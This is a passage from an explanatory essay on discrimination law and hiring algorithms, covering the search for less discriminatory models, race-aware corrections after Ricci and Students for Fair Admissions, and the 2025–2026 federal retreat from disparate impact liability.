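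A long search can mislead the developer because the best result is partly luck. Suppose 20 versions of the screener all have a true gap of nine percentage points between the groups' selection rates, and the developer tests each on a fresh sample of 600 people from group A and 400 from group B. The luckiest version would typically show a gap of about four points. If the developer chose that version, its gap in use would still be nine points. Testing every version on the same people usually reduces this effect but does not remove it. The developer should therefore test the chosen model again on records that were not used to train the models or choose between them.

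The other worry is that a search could go on for ever, since the next model might always be better. Hays and colleagues treat this as a problem of when to stop. The developer first decides how small a reduction in the gap would no longer justify the cost of training another model. After each model, it estimates the expected benefit of one more:

expected benefit = chance that the next model beats the best so far × average improvement if it does

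The developer knows neither factor, but it can calculate an upper limit for each. The improvement cannot be larger than the gap that remains. The chance of beating the best of *t* models is at most

1 − [(t − 1)/δ + 1]^(−1/(t − 1))

where δ is the risk the developer accepts that the limit will turn out to be wrong. The limit holds whenever the developer chooses to stop.

Suppose the smallest gap found so far is 4.5 points and δ is 5%. After 60 models, the chance that the next one will be better is at most 11%, so the expected benefit is at most half a point. After 500 models, the chance is below 2% and the expected benefit below a tenth of a point. These limits are cautious because they assume that any better model would remove the whole gap. In the experiments, the true benefit of another model had fallen to hundredths of a percent after about 60 models, and in several cases after fewer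 than ten.

A developer could show a court this calculation as evidence that it searched long enough. But the calculation covers only the retraining procedure the developer chose. If all 500 versions of the screener used career gaps as an input, the calculation would not reveal that removing this input helps. It also assumes that random measurement error understates later record-low gaps by at least as much as earlier ones. Finally, the developer sets the stopping threshold, although an outsider can infer from the decision to stop how little value the developer placed on reducing the gap.

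### Formal limits

Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) conclude in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that no purely quantitative definition of a less discriminatory algorithm will work, and that the law must rely on a standard of reasonableness. They also identify mathematical and computational limits on how efficiently a firm can search for one, but describe these limits as "weak" in a formal sense.

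One mathematical limit is on how accurate a model with equal selection rates can be. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants from each group, 500 from group A and 300 from group B would do well, so a perfect model leaves a gap of 20 percentage points in selection rates. Narrowing that gap by one person means either rejecting a suitable applicant from group A or selecting an unsuitable one from group B. Closing it completely therefore takes at least 200 mistakes in 2,000 decisions, so no model with equal selection rates can be more than 90% accurate. A model that is 95% accurate must have a gap of at least 10 points.

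At 81% accuracy, this arithmetic does not rule out equal selection rates. Mediocre models, which are common in hiring, leave the most room for improvement. But the calculation gives only an outer limit, which a developer may be unable to reach with the features available. For most modern types of model, nobody can check every possibility to find the least discriminatory one. Black and colleagues therefore ask for a reasonable search rather than the best possible result.

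### What an outsider can prove

Unless courts accept a duty to search for a less discriminatory model, applicants have to find one themselves. Kim and Eisler argue that the use of a model at least makes this possible, because an expert can test a concrete alternative to it. But the expert needs data and computing power. Chien and colleagues list five problems where they think research could help investigators, and the first is finding an equally accurate and less discriminatory algorithm.

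In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a less discriminatory model exists without building one. In their example, an employer uses a large model to score applications and video interviews. A rejected applicant cannot afford to train a comparable model, and the developer may refuse to share the original or its training data, calling them trade secrets. The applicant could instead estimate the Pareto frontier, which is the set of best achievable trade-offs between performance and discrimination. If the employer's model is well short of the frontier, a less discriminatory model with comparable performance must exist.

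To estimate the frontier directly, an auditor would have to train many large models, which costs more than training a single alternative. Cen and colleagues instead use a scaling law, a formula that describes how results change as models and datasets grow. The formula they derive gives an upper limit on the prediction error of the best models at each level of disparity. An auditor can train as few as seven small models, fit the formula to their results, and calculate where the frontier should lie for a model as large as the employer's.

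The auditor needs some test data, a small sample of the training data, and estimates of the model's size and the amount of training data. The defendant would have to provide most of this, but it could keep the model and the rest of its training data private.

The method is promising but not yet ready to decide a case. Cen and colleagues tested it on artificial data. The formula still worked when the data broke some of its assumptions, but real résumés and interviews could break them in other ways. The method also measures performance by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes heavily, whereas an employer may care only about who makes the shortlist.

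Relying on the estimated frontier also presents a legal problem, because it shows that a better model should exist but does not produce one. An employer could argue that it was never offered an alternative to refuse, and courts that reject speculative alternatives might agree. An applicant could more realistically use the estimate to persuade a judge to order the developer to hand over its model or search for a better one itself.

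### Does reducing a disparity cost accuracy at all?

All these comparisons treat measured accuracy as true accuracy. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026) argue in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* that, when the recorded outcome is biased, this overstates the accuracy lost by making a model fairer. They reanalysed the COMPAS data that ProPublica published.

They first used causal methods, which try to separate the effect of race from that of other characteristics, to estimate how much racial bias was in the data and how much the model added. They found that common regression models increased the bias. They then applied fairness constraints, which limit how far a model's predictions may differ between groups, and concluded that these constraints did not reduce the kind of accuracy that matters. They report equivalent results for mortgage lending.

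Their explanation is that the data record later arrests or charges, not crimes. If police are more likely to catch Black reoffenders than white ones, a constraint that reduces the predicted difference will appear to reduce accuracy even if it brings the predictions closer to actual reoffending. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai put COMPAS's maximum accuracy at around 65%, about what people with no criminal justice expertise achieve, so there was little accuracy to lose in any case.

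The strength of this argument depends on how biased the records are. The recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If every charge was justified, the true rates could be equal only if white reoffenders were charged about 76% as often as Black reoffenders (39/51). If the disparity in policing was smaller than that, complete equality would still reduce accuracy somewhat. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai say no reliable data exist on who commits crimes, as opposed to who is arrested. That gives their critics less reason to be confident that fairness reduces public safety, but it also means the COMPAS data cannot prove the opposite.

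Estimates of how much bias comes from the data and how much from the model are also uncertain. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai call ProPublica's file the COMPAS training dataset, but the journalists compiled it from county records years after the developer had built the program. Researchers can use the file to study how new models behave when trained on it, but not to determine what the original training data contributed to COMPAS. Causal estimates of the effect of race also depend on which other characteristics researchers hold constant, and some of those, such as prior arrests, may reflect biased policing.

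The same reasoning could help the applicants in the screener case, where accuracy is measured against supervisors' ratings. If those supervisors underrated group B, the version that doesn't use career gaps might predict actual performance better than the original, even though its measured accuracy is 80% and the original's is 81%.

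## When correcting a model for race or sex is itself discrimination

Suppose group A is white and group B is Black. The version of the résumé screener that ignores career gaps advances more Black applicants, and the developer found it by comparing results by race. If the employer keeps the original screener, rejected Black applicants may bring a disparate impact claim, because Black applicants advance at 70% of the white rate. If the employer switches to the new version because of those figures, a rejected white applicant may claim disparate treatment. Title VII protects Black and white applicants on the same terms, as the Supreme Court unanimously confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). A developer who corrects a model for sex has the same problem.

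### The New Haven firefighters

The main authority on this conflict is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The results would govern promotions for two years, and many candidates had studied for months at their own expense. The contractor that designed the exams tried to make them fair by interviewing a disproportionate number of minority firefighters when it analysed the jobs and by putting two minority assessors on every three-person oral exam panel.

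White candidates still did much better. On the captain's exam, 64% of them passed, compared with 37.5% of Black candidates and 37.5% of Hispanic candidates. The ten people eligible for the eight vacant lieutenant posts were all white. Of the nine eligible for the seven captain posts, seven were white and two were Hispanic. People on both sides threatened to sue. The city's civil service board split two to two, so it did not certify the results.

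A group of white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued. The trial court ruled for the city, reasoning that wanting to avoid a test with a disparate impact is not the same as intending to discriminate, and the appeals court agreed. The Supreme Court reversed, five to four. The majority held that, whatever the city's aim, it had discarded the results because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment unless the city had a lawful justification.

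To justify discarding the results, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that using them would have made it liable for disparate impact. The Court took this test from constitutional cases about government programmes that remedy past discrimination. The pass rates alone did not meet it, although their ratio of 0.59 is far below four-fifths. New Haven also needed strong evidence that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid alternative with less disparate impact, and it had strong evidence of neither. One proposal was to count the written part for 30% of the mark instead of 60%, but nobody had shown that this would identify good officers equally well. The law firm Ogletree quotes the Court's warning that fear of litigation alone cannot justify an employer's reliance on race.

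The majority treated designing a test differently from discarding its results. Before giving a test, an employer may consider how to make it fair to people of every race, and the Court found no fault with the contractor's choice of interviewees and assessors. Once New Haven had the results, however, it knew who would lose a promotion if it discarded them, and those people had prepared for the exam the city had announced.

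Pauline Kim, in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), reads *Ricci* as protecting candidates' reliance on a test they had studied for. She thinks it has little bearing on most models, because applicants don't spend months studying for a tool like a résumé screener. The Second Circuit's decision in *Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013), which came after *Ricci*, supports her. A white candidate missed a promotion after the city replaced its exam, and the court ruled against him even assuming the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results.

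But the *Ricci* majority objected to a decision made because of race, and that objection does not depend on how long the candidates studied. An employer that scores 1,000 applicants, dislikes the racial make-up of the shortlist and reruns the search with another version of the model is close to New Haven's position. If it instead changes the model before the next vacancy opens, its position is closer to Buffalo's.

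Bent (2020), in *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?*, thinks an employer that corrects its model usually could not show a strong basis in evidence. An accurate model probably satisfies business necessity, and in his view any fairness constraint makes it less accurate, so the corrected model is not an equally valid alternative. Research on model multiplicity weakens the second point. In the earlier example, a new random seed raised the ratio from 0.70 to 0.75 with no loss of accuracy. An employer with such a result has evidence of an equally valid alternative, which New Haven lacked.

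### The ban on adjusting test scores

Section 703(l) of Title VII bars employers outright from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cut-offs for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

Congress added the ban in 1991 because of the General Aptitude Test Battery, which the Department of Labor used in referring jobseekers to employers. To avoid a disparate impact, the department converted each raw score into a percentile within the candidate's own racial group, a practice critics called race-norming. Referrals depended on this percentile. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate in the 45th percentile and a Black candidate in the 83rd.

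The Fifth Circuit held in *Dean v. City of Shreveport* (2006) that even a valid affirmative action plan does not excuse race-norming. Courts have been more lenient about physical tests. In *Bauer v. Lynch* (2016), the Fourth Circuit said the FBI could require 30 push-ups of men and 14 of women if the two standards were equally demanding.

Section 703(l) of Title VII applies to "employment related tests", but Congress did not define the phrase, so it is unclear whether a model's score is one. Bent argues it is not. Title VII also uses the broader phrase "employment practice", and the Americans with Disabilities Act lists "employment tests or other selection criteria", which suggests a test is only one kind of selection criterion. The 1991 debates in Congress were about ability tests that candidates took. On his reading, section 703(l) would not stop an employer with a valid affirmative action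 plan from interviewing white applicants with a school grade average of 3.0 and minority applicants with 2.75.

The textual argument is good, but it fits some products better than others. A résumé screener scores records that already exist, while software that sets applicants a timed puzzle or marks their answers in a video interview looks much more like a test. A judge might also think that a score used to rank applicants serves the same purpose as the Labor Department's percentiles, whatever data went into it. An employer whose model falls outside section 703(l) must still answer a claim under Title VII's general ban on disparate treatment.

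### Corrections in order of legal risk

Developers can use data on race or sex at many stages, and the legal risk depends largely on how close that use is to the decision about an individual applicant. The order below applies to employers under Title VII and is an inference from cases about exams, recruitment and school admissions.

| Correction | What the data on race or sex do | Risk of a disparate treatment claim succeeding |
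|---|---|---|
| Measuring disparities | Show how each group fares | Very low |
| Collecting better data | Show which records are missing or biased | Low |
| Dropping a feature | Show which features cause a disparity | Low if the feature has another fault |
| Choosing between models | Show which finished model has the smallest disparity | Uncertain, and higher if accuracy falls |
| Reweighting training data | Set how much each past record counts | Uncertain |
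| Penalising disparity in training | Shape the rule that the model learns | Uncertain to high |
| Separate cut-offs | Help decide each applicant's result | Very high |

Measuring a disparity doesn't change anyone's score. In *Morales v. Daley* (2000), a federal court in Texas rejected a challenge to the census questions on race, distinguishing between collecting demographic data and using it to classify people. An employer takes a greater risk by ignoring a disparity it has found, because the people it rejects can use the finding as evidence.

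A developer with few records from group B can collect more, so that the model learns what predicts good work in that group. The developer can also remove bad records, such as, in Pauline Kim's example, ratings from supervisors who marked Black employees down although they were as productive as others. Without those ratings some white applicants may do worse, but they were never entitled to the advantage the ratings gave them. In *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), an employer advertised a job nationally to attract a diverse field and then hired a woman. The Eighth Circuit held that having to compete with more qualified people was not a legal harm to the man who lost out. Kim considers it equally safe to change a model's target to avoid a disparity, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the health-care program, because this involves no decision about anyone on the basis of race.

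Dropping a feature applies the same rule to every applicant, but the employer's reason for dropping it matters. Kim mentions a screening model that favoured people who had played lacrosse at high school. A developer could remove that feature as irrelevant to the job. She is less sure about software that automatically removes features correlated with race until the disparity is small enough. If the developer of the résumé screener can show that career gaps do little to predict future work, the employer has a good answer to a white applicant's claim. That answer would be much weaker if the employer had only a log showing that the developer deleted features until the ratio passed 0.80.

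Choosing between finished models raises the same issue more directly, even if each model ignores the applicant's race, because the developer compares their results by race before picking one. Bent compares this to trying one neutral selection method, checking it against the four-fifths rule, rejecting it and trying the next. He concedes that a court might see this as a quota. The risk is lowest when the models are equally accurate, because the employer then gives up no accuracy to improve the ratio of selection rates. Banks and colleagues think a court following *Ricci*'s reasoning could find discrimination where an employer accepts a less accurate model to narrow a racial gap.

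It also matters whether anybody loses a place. If the version without career gaps advances 18 more Black applicants than the original and the same 180 white applicants, no white applicant is worse off at that stage. But if the employer can interview only 264 people, the 18 additional applicants displace 18 others, some of whom are probably white.

Reweighting makes some past records count for more than others in training. Imagine records on 600 employees from group A, of whom 300 had good ratings, and 400 from group B, of whom 120 did. Overall, 42% had good ratings. A common method weights each record so that good ratings become equally frequent in both groups:

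weight = (number in group × overall share with that rating) / (number in group with that rating)

A good rating from group B then counts as 400 × 0.42 / 120 = 1.4 records, and one from group A as 600 × 0.42 / 300 = 0.84. Poor ratings count as 0.83 in group B and 1.16 in group A. The trained model doesn't use an applicant's group as an input, but it has learned from data weighted so that both groups have the same share of good ratings.

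A simpler scheme would count every record from group B as 1.5, so that the smaller group has as much influence on the model as the larger one. This resembles the oversampling that the Court accepted in *Ricci*. The first scheme is riskier because it changes how successful each group appears to have been. An employer could defend it with evidence that supervisors had underrated group B. Without such evidence, it looks like an attempt to balance the results. Banks and colleagues also list retraining on reweighted data as a step that a court could condemn.

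A developer can also use race in training but withhold it when the model scores applicants. Instead of minimising prediction error alone, the computer minimises

prediction error + λ × gap between the groups' average scores

where λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to reduce the gap. Vendors of hiring software advertise methods of this type, according to Kim, probably to signal that they comply with the law. The model can shrink the gap only through the features it is allowed to see, so it may reward features that are common in group B even if they say nothing about the job. A white applicant could call that a racial preference by proxy. Kim regards the law here as quite uncertain, and thinks a model that aims at equal selection rates for their own sake is the most exposed.

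Separate cut-offs use race in the decision itself. To equalise the original screener's selection rates at 30%, the employer would lower the cut-off for group B until 120 of its members advanced instead of 84. Two people with the same score could then get different outcomes because of race. Section 703(l) forbids this if the score is a test, and a disparate-treatment claim is straightforward even if it is not. In lending, Ho and Xiang (2020) write in *Affirmative Algorithms*, such cut-offs would violate the Equal Credit Opportunity Act's ban on race-based decisions.

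Adding race to the model as an input has much the same legal weakness, though it can make predictions better for everyone. Ho and Xiang describe a technology company whose model counts elective computer science courses. The count predicts performance well for the majority but predicts almost nothing for minority students, because those who felt unwelcome in the courses took fewer of them. Unless the model has race as an input, it cannot weigh the courses differently for each group and will turn away good minority candidates. Kim argues that this use of race should be lawful because it does not mechanically favour any group. That argument is hard to reconcile with *Manhart*, in which accurate predictions did not excuse treating individual women differently.

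### Is a correction affirmative action?

Ho and Xiang argue that courts will probably see most of these methods as affirmative action. Their analysis mainly concerns government bodies, which must satisfy strict scrutiny when they classify people by race, even for a benign purpose. This means showing that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. In *Gratz v. Bollinger* (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a university's practice of giving minority applicants 20 extra points on a 150-point scale. On the same day, it upheld a law school's flexible, individual consideration of race. The law school's approach cannot be reproduced in a model, because any preference in a model is numerical.

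Ho and Xiang therefore look to cases on public contracts, where courts have allowed numerical preferences if a government body could document its part in past discrimination. The size of the correction should match the harm. If a university could show that its preference for the children of alumni had put minority applicants at an average disadvantage of 20 points, it would have grounds for giving them 20 points. This would give developers a principled way to set the size of a correction, but few could use it. Ho and Xiang admit that an agency whose model learned from another organisation's data would struggle to show its own responsibility. A company that sells one screener to thousands of employers would find this even harder.

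Pauline Kim argues that the first question is whether correcting a model discriminates at all, because an employer needs the affirmative action defence only if it has discriminated. Being aware of race, she says, is not discrimination. She also denies that there is a neutral model to compare the corrected one with. A different sample or random seed would have changed many individual results anyway, so a rejected white applicant cannot easily prove that race was the cause. She adds that treating every correction as suspect would discourage employers from looking for bias.

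Bent answers an earlier version of this argument by distinguishing between discarding a biased model and repairing it. Amazon abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that had marked down résumés containing the word "women's", and no man could have sued over that. Repairing a model with a fairness constraint is different, he argues, because a person has told the computer to take race into account. A plaintiff could prove causation by rerunning the model without the constraint. Any rejected applicant whom the unconstrained model would have hired has a strong claim.

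Which of them is right depends on the correction. Kim's point about the missing baseline is convincing when a developer collects new data or redefines the target, since nobody can say which model would otherwise have existed. It is less convincing when the developer adds a penalty during training, because the developer can train the model twice with the same data and seed, once with the penalty and once with its weight, λ, set to zero, and see whose results change. If the developer's records show that it was about to release the version without the penalty, a court would have an obvious baseline.

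Bent accepts that a fairness constraint is disparate treatment on its face, and looks for a defence in two Supreme Court decisions on voluntary affirmative action. *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) upheld a plan that reserved half the places on a training scheme for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs matched their share of the local labour force. *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) upheld the promotion of a woman at an agency where all 238 skilled craft workers were men. Under these cases, a private employer may correct a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job, as long as the plan does not unnecessarily harm other workers or maintain a fixed balance permanently.

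Technology companies with few women could meet the first condition, but many employers could not. Bent proposes extending the defence to any employer whose own tests show that an uncorrected model would probably have a disparate impact. He cites EEOC regulations that allow employers to take affirmative action when a practice they are considering is likely to have an adverse impact, but no Supreme Court decision goes that far.

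### After *Students for Fair Admissions*

All three works appeared before *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), in which the Supreme Court ended race-conscious admissions at public and private universities. Harvard and the University of North Carolina had considered each applicant's race. The Court reasoned that because places are limited, preferring some applicants because of race disadvantages others. It also warned universities not to recreate the same system through application essays or other means.

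The decision applied the Constitution and Title VI, so it does not directly govern private employers. Banks and colleagues point out that it covered private universities only because nobody disputed that Title VI sets the same standard as the Constitution. But Title VII's wording is close to Title VI's, as Justice Gorsuch stressed in a concurring opinion, and lawyers now use the decision to attack employers' diversity programmes.

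Separate cut-offs and the use of race as an input are the hardest methods to defend under this reasoning, since both treat applicants differently because of race. Kim's defence of some models that use race when scoring people is therefore much weaker than it was in 2022. Training penalties and outcome-based reweighting are also open to challenge because of the warning about indirect methods. An opponent can argue that the developer used proxies to give group B a preference it could not give openly. The decision gives no reason to stop measuring disparities, collecting better data or removing irrelevant features.

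The other two positions survive in part. The Court still recognised remedying specific, identified discrimination as a compelling interest, which leaves Ho and Xiang's approach open to a public body with the necessary evidence. It did not overrule *Weber* or *Johnson*, so lower courts must still apply them, but Bent's proposal to extend them is now unlikely to succeed.

A later case, *Coalition for TJ v. Fairfax County School Board* (2023), is closer to the choice between models. A Virginia school board replaced a selective high school's entrance exam with a process that reserved places for top pupils from every middle school. Officials hoped for a more diverse intake, but assessors did not know applicants' race. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. The Fourth Circuit upheld the new process, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. The ruling favours a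 developer who picks a race-blind model partly for its racial results. But Banks and colleagues note that Justice Alito, dissenting from the refusal to hear the case, argued that a neutral policy can be intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change a school's racial composition. They expect the Court to move that way, citing its 2026 voting-rights decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* and a Justice Department opinion issued soon afterwards.

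None of these cases concerned a debiased model. Pauline Kim wrote in 2022 that no court had yet decided the exact question, and the September 2026 essay by Banks and colleagues cites no such ruling. Courts have not yet decided whether a résumé score is a test under section 703(l), or whether a penalty in training makes a rejection "because of" race when the finished model does not take race as an input. They also have to decide which model to compare with the corrected one. If the developer keeps the uncorrected version, a white plaintiff can make that comparison, but the same version may be the employer's best evidence that the correction did not reduce accuracy.

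## The dispute over liability without intent, and who can still enforce it

The applicants rejected by the résumé screener rely on the rule, known as disparate impact, that an employer can be liable for a disparity nobody intended. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the rest of the federal government on the law, told the EEOC that reading Title VII this way is unconstitutional. Federal agencies had already been abandoning disparate impact for more than a year. The applicants' prospects now depend on whether the Office is right and who is still willing to bring a case.

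### Two accounts of disparate impact

On one account, disparate impact is a way to uncover hidden intent. An employer that wants to exclude a group will rarely say so, but if it insists on a requirement that excludes the group and has little to do with the job, a court may suspect that exclusion was the aim. Justice Scalia suggested in a separate opinion in the New Haven firefighters case that the doctrine might serve to "smoke out" intentional discrimination.

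The other account is that disparate impact law prohibits unjustified barriers, so a requirement that keeps people out of jobs they could do is unlawful whatever the employer intended. This is the more natural reading of *Griggs*, in which the Supreme Court accepted a finding that Duke Power had no discriminatory purpose and still ruled against the company.

The choice between the two matters more for a model than for a rule that a person wrote, because a disparity in a model's results is weaker evidence of anyone's motives. Suppose two employers in every 100 want to exclude group B, and both end up with an unjustified disparity. If the other 98 write their own selection rules, perhaps 10% of them produce such a disparity by accident. The chance that an unjustified disparity reflects intent is then

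2 / (2 + 9.8) = 17%

If they use trained models, accidents are likely to be more common, because training picks up proxies and biased labels that nobody chose. With an accident rate of 50%, the chance falls to 2/(2 + 49), or about 4%. These figures are invented, but the chance falls whenever accidents become more common.

If the screener learned from biased ratings and the employer did not know, there is no intent to uncover, and the applicants could win only on the second account. A test for hidden intent can also indicate intent where there is none. A manager who rejected everyone using a particular web browser would seem to be hiding a motive, but a model that did the same would probably have picked up a quirk in old records.

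### The Office's constitutional argument

The Office adopts the first account and argues that the Constitution requires it:

1. Nearly every hiring practice has a disparate impact on some protected group.
2. If the law makes employers liable for such disparities, it pressures them to make decisions by race.
3. An employer that changes a practice in order to alter the racial balance discriminates intentionally, even if the new practice does not mention race.
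4. The government may not discriminate by race, or compel or encourage private employers to do so, unless it can satisfy strict scrutiny.
5. If a statute would raise serious constitutional problems on one reading, and another reading is fairly possible, lawyers and courts should adopt the other.
6. Title VII can fairly be read as covering only practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

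The Office concludes that this narrow reading is correct and that the EEOC's guidelines, including the *Uniform Guidelines*, are unlawful. It does not say that Title VII itself is void.

The Office's main example of the pressure on employers is New Haven's decision to discard its exam results. The Supreme Court also warned in its 2015 housing case, *Inclusive Communities*, that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise "serious constitutional questions". On strict scrutiny, the Office says Congress never showed that racial classifications under Title VII were necessary to remedy specific past discrimination.

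### The three corrections, applied to the screener

The Office says that three limits on disparate impact claims are all essential. Under the first, a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful for a valid purpose to count as a business necessity. The Office also presumes that common requirements are job-related, including aptitude tests and high-school graduation requirements, although the Supreme Court struck down Duke Power's use of both in *Griggs*.

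Under this test, the employer could probably defend the screener by showing any plausible link between its scores and later ratings. It would not need a study that met the *Uniform Guidelines*, which the Office criticises for demanding 34 "essential" items of documentation for criterion validity alone. The applicants' strongest argument would be that the screener used a feature with no apparent connection to the job, such as browser choice. The employer would answer that the court should judge the score as a whole.

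The second correction is that the applicants would have to identify the screener in their complaint and state facts that make it plausible that the screener itself caused the disparity. At that point they have usually seen only their own rejections, not the selection rates of 21% and 30%. Even with the employer's records, they would have to show that the disparity did not come from an outside factor, and the employer would point to differences in schooling or work history.

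The third correction requires the applicants to prove that an alternative is equally effective, taking cost into account. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins. The version of the screener trained with a new random seed might meet this standard, since it is as accurate as the original and has a smaller disparity. The version without career gaps would probably fail because its measured accuracy is one point lower.

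The Office reasons that an employer that refuses an alternative with no drawbacks probably wants the disparity. Applicants could therefore still bring some claims even on the narrow reading, because developers can often find equally accurate models with smaller disparities. But this reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Office's claim that changing a practice to alter the racial balance is itself discrimination. An employer that refuses the new-seed version gives Black applicants evidence of intent, but may face a claim from white applicants if it adopts that version to improve the ratio.

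### Replies to the Office

Employers do face pressure, but the Office probably overstates it. Even before the opinion, an employer with a disparity could defend itself by showing that its practice was job-related. It could also drop a bad requirement for everyone, as Duke Power could have done with its diploma rule. Employers that find validation expensive may still be tempted to balance their numbers instead, but the Office gives no figures on how many do.

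Banks and colleagues offer a second reply, about what counts as deciding by race. They point out that a model can produce a racial disparity, or rely on proxies for race, without any person considering race. A person considers it only when trying to reduce the disparity. On the Office's view, courts would therefore be most suspicious of the one step meant to help the disadvantaged group. Banks and colleagues prefer to read the Constitution as distinguishing between using race to maintain a racial hierarchy and using it to dismantle one. They admit that the current Supreme Court has rejected that distinction, so their reply is better as an argument about what the law should be than as a prediction of what the Court will do.

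The text of the Civil Rights Act of 1991 is the greatest difficulty for the Office's position. The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, objects in its *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that the Office ignores what Congress intended when it amended Title VII. The Act's wording supports this objection, because its test for disparate impact does not mention intent. Congress also barred business necessity as a defence to intentional discrimination, and it allowed compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but not for disparate impact. These provisions make little sense if a disparate impact claim is only a way of proving intent.

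The Office's standard for alternatives has a similar problem. When it summarises the statute, it inserts "an equally effective" in brackets before "alternative employment practice". It cites *Wards Cove* for that standard, though Congress told courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood the day before that decision.

If the narrow reading is not fairly possible, a court cannot adopt it merely to avoid a constitutional problem and would have to decide whether the statute is constitutional as written. Richard Primus, the legal scholar whom the Office quotes for the phrase "evidentiary device", concluded in 2003 that equal protection does not forbid disparate impact laws, as Banks and colleagues note.

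The Office's argument is mostly about race, but its reading of Title VII would also restrict claims about sex and religion. Courts review government classifications by sex less strictly than those by race, so the constitutional case for narrowing a woman's claim is weaker. The Office does not address older applicants' disparate impact claims, which fall under a different statute, because the Constitution does not treat age as a suspect classification.

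### What *Callais* decided

The Office relies heavily on the Supreme Court's decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case decided six weeks earlier. A federal judge had found that Louisiana's congressional map probably violated section 2 of the Voting Rights Act because it had only one majority-Black district. The state drew a second, and other voters challenged the new map as racial discrimination.

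The Court struck down the new map by six votes to three. It held that complying with section 2 can justify using race to draw districts, but that section 2 had not required Louisiana to do so. Congress had amended section 2 in 1982 to cover voting rules with discriminatory results. The Court now held that a state is liable only when the circumstances support a strong inference of intentional discrimination. Justice Kagan, dissenting, said the majority had turned a test of effects into a test of purpose.

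Title VII, like Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, contains a test of effects that Congress wrote into the statute. But part of the Court's reasoning about Section 2 does not apply to private employers. Section 2 enforces the Fifteenth Amendment, which bans only intentional discrimination in voting, and the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot enforce a right by changing what the right is. Congress regulates private employers mainly under its power over commerce, which has no such limit. The reasoning threatens claims against state employers more, because Congress relied on its power to enforce the Fourteenth Amendment when it let their staff sue for damages.

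The other part of the Court's reasoning, that the government must not push anyone into racial discrimination, could extend to employment, and Banks and colleagues fear that it will. They see no reason why disparate impact law elsewhere would fare better when so clear an instruction from Congress was not enough in *Callais*. They also cite the Court's reference to "our colorblind Constitution" in a later voting order, *Allen v. Milligan*. The Office quotes that order near the start of its opinion, but replaces mentions of vote dilution and the Voting Rights Act with disparate impact and Title VII in brackets. The Court itself has not made that substitution. *Callais* did not overrule *Griggs* or *Inclusive Communities*, and it did not decide whether Title VII or the Fair Housing Act is constitutional.

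*Callais* may help applicants on one point. The Court observed that computers now make it easy to find a map that meets all of a state's legitimate goals with greater racial balance, if one exists. The same is often true of models. But the Court also barred plaintiffs from using race as a criterion in drawing such a map. If judges applied that rule to hiring, applicants could still propose a model retrained with a new random seed, but probably not one trained with a penalty for racial disparity.

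### The federal retreat

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which set a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible". The order directed agencies to give such enforcement low priority and the Attorney General to repeal or amend rules under Title VI, which covers programmes that take federal money, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. The EEOC closed all its pending disparate impact charges by 30 September 2025, according to Lexology Pro's *Uncertain future of disparate impact*.

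In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI rules. The Transportation Department announced a similar change in June 2026 (Claims Journal, *Trump Transportation Department Rescinds 'Disparate Impact' Civil Rights Regulation*, 2026), and the Education Department followed in July (ABC News, *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule*, 2026).

The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) proposed on 14 January 2026 to remove its disparate impact regulations. HUD (2026) traces them to a 2013 rule that set out how courts should divide the burden of proof. The department had apparently not issued a final rule by early December. Georgetown Law's *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that the Fair Housing Act would still offer protection without the regulations, but courts would be left to interpret the Act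 and cases would become more complex.

In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau finalised a change to Regulation B, its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, in April 2026. Bloomberg Government's *US Fair Lending Enforcement Curbed Under Trump CFPB's Final Rule* (2026) reported that the bureau would stop using disparate impact under the Act. Before the change took effect on 21 July, the Office of Legal Counsel issued its second opinion, on 12 June, which concluded that the Act creates no disparate impact liability. This goes further than its opinion on employment, since Congress had written disparate impact into the employment statute but put no similar provision in the credit statute.

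The EEOC acted on the employment opinion within weeks. On 29 June it withdrew its affirmative action guidelines, which had allowed employers to respond to a likely adverse impact. Employers can no longer cite good-faith reliance on them as a defence, according to Venable's *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026). In July, according to Law360's *EEOC Takes Key Step Toward Scrapping Workforce Data Reports*, the commission voted to propose ending the reports in which employers state the race and sex of their workers. Kim and Eisler had wanted to use those reports as the model for disclosing what algorithms do.

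The plan to withdraw the *Uniform Guidelines* had reached the White House by 20 October. The National Law Review reported that the government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November and an effective date in January 2027. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December. Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance* reported that the agency had also revoked its guidance on employers' use of arrest and conviction records on 29 October.

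### Whom the opinions bind

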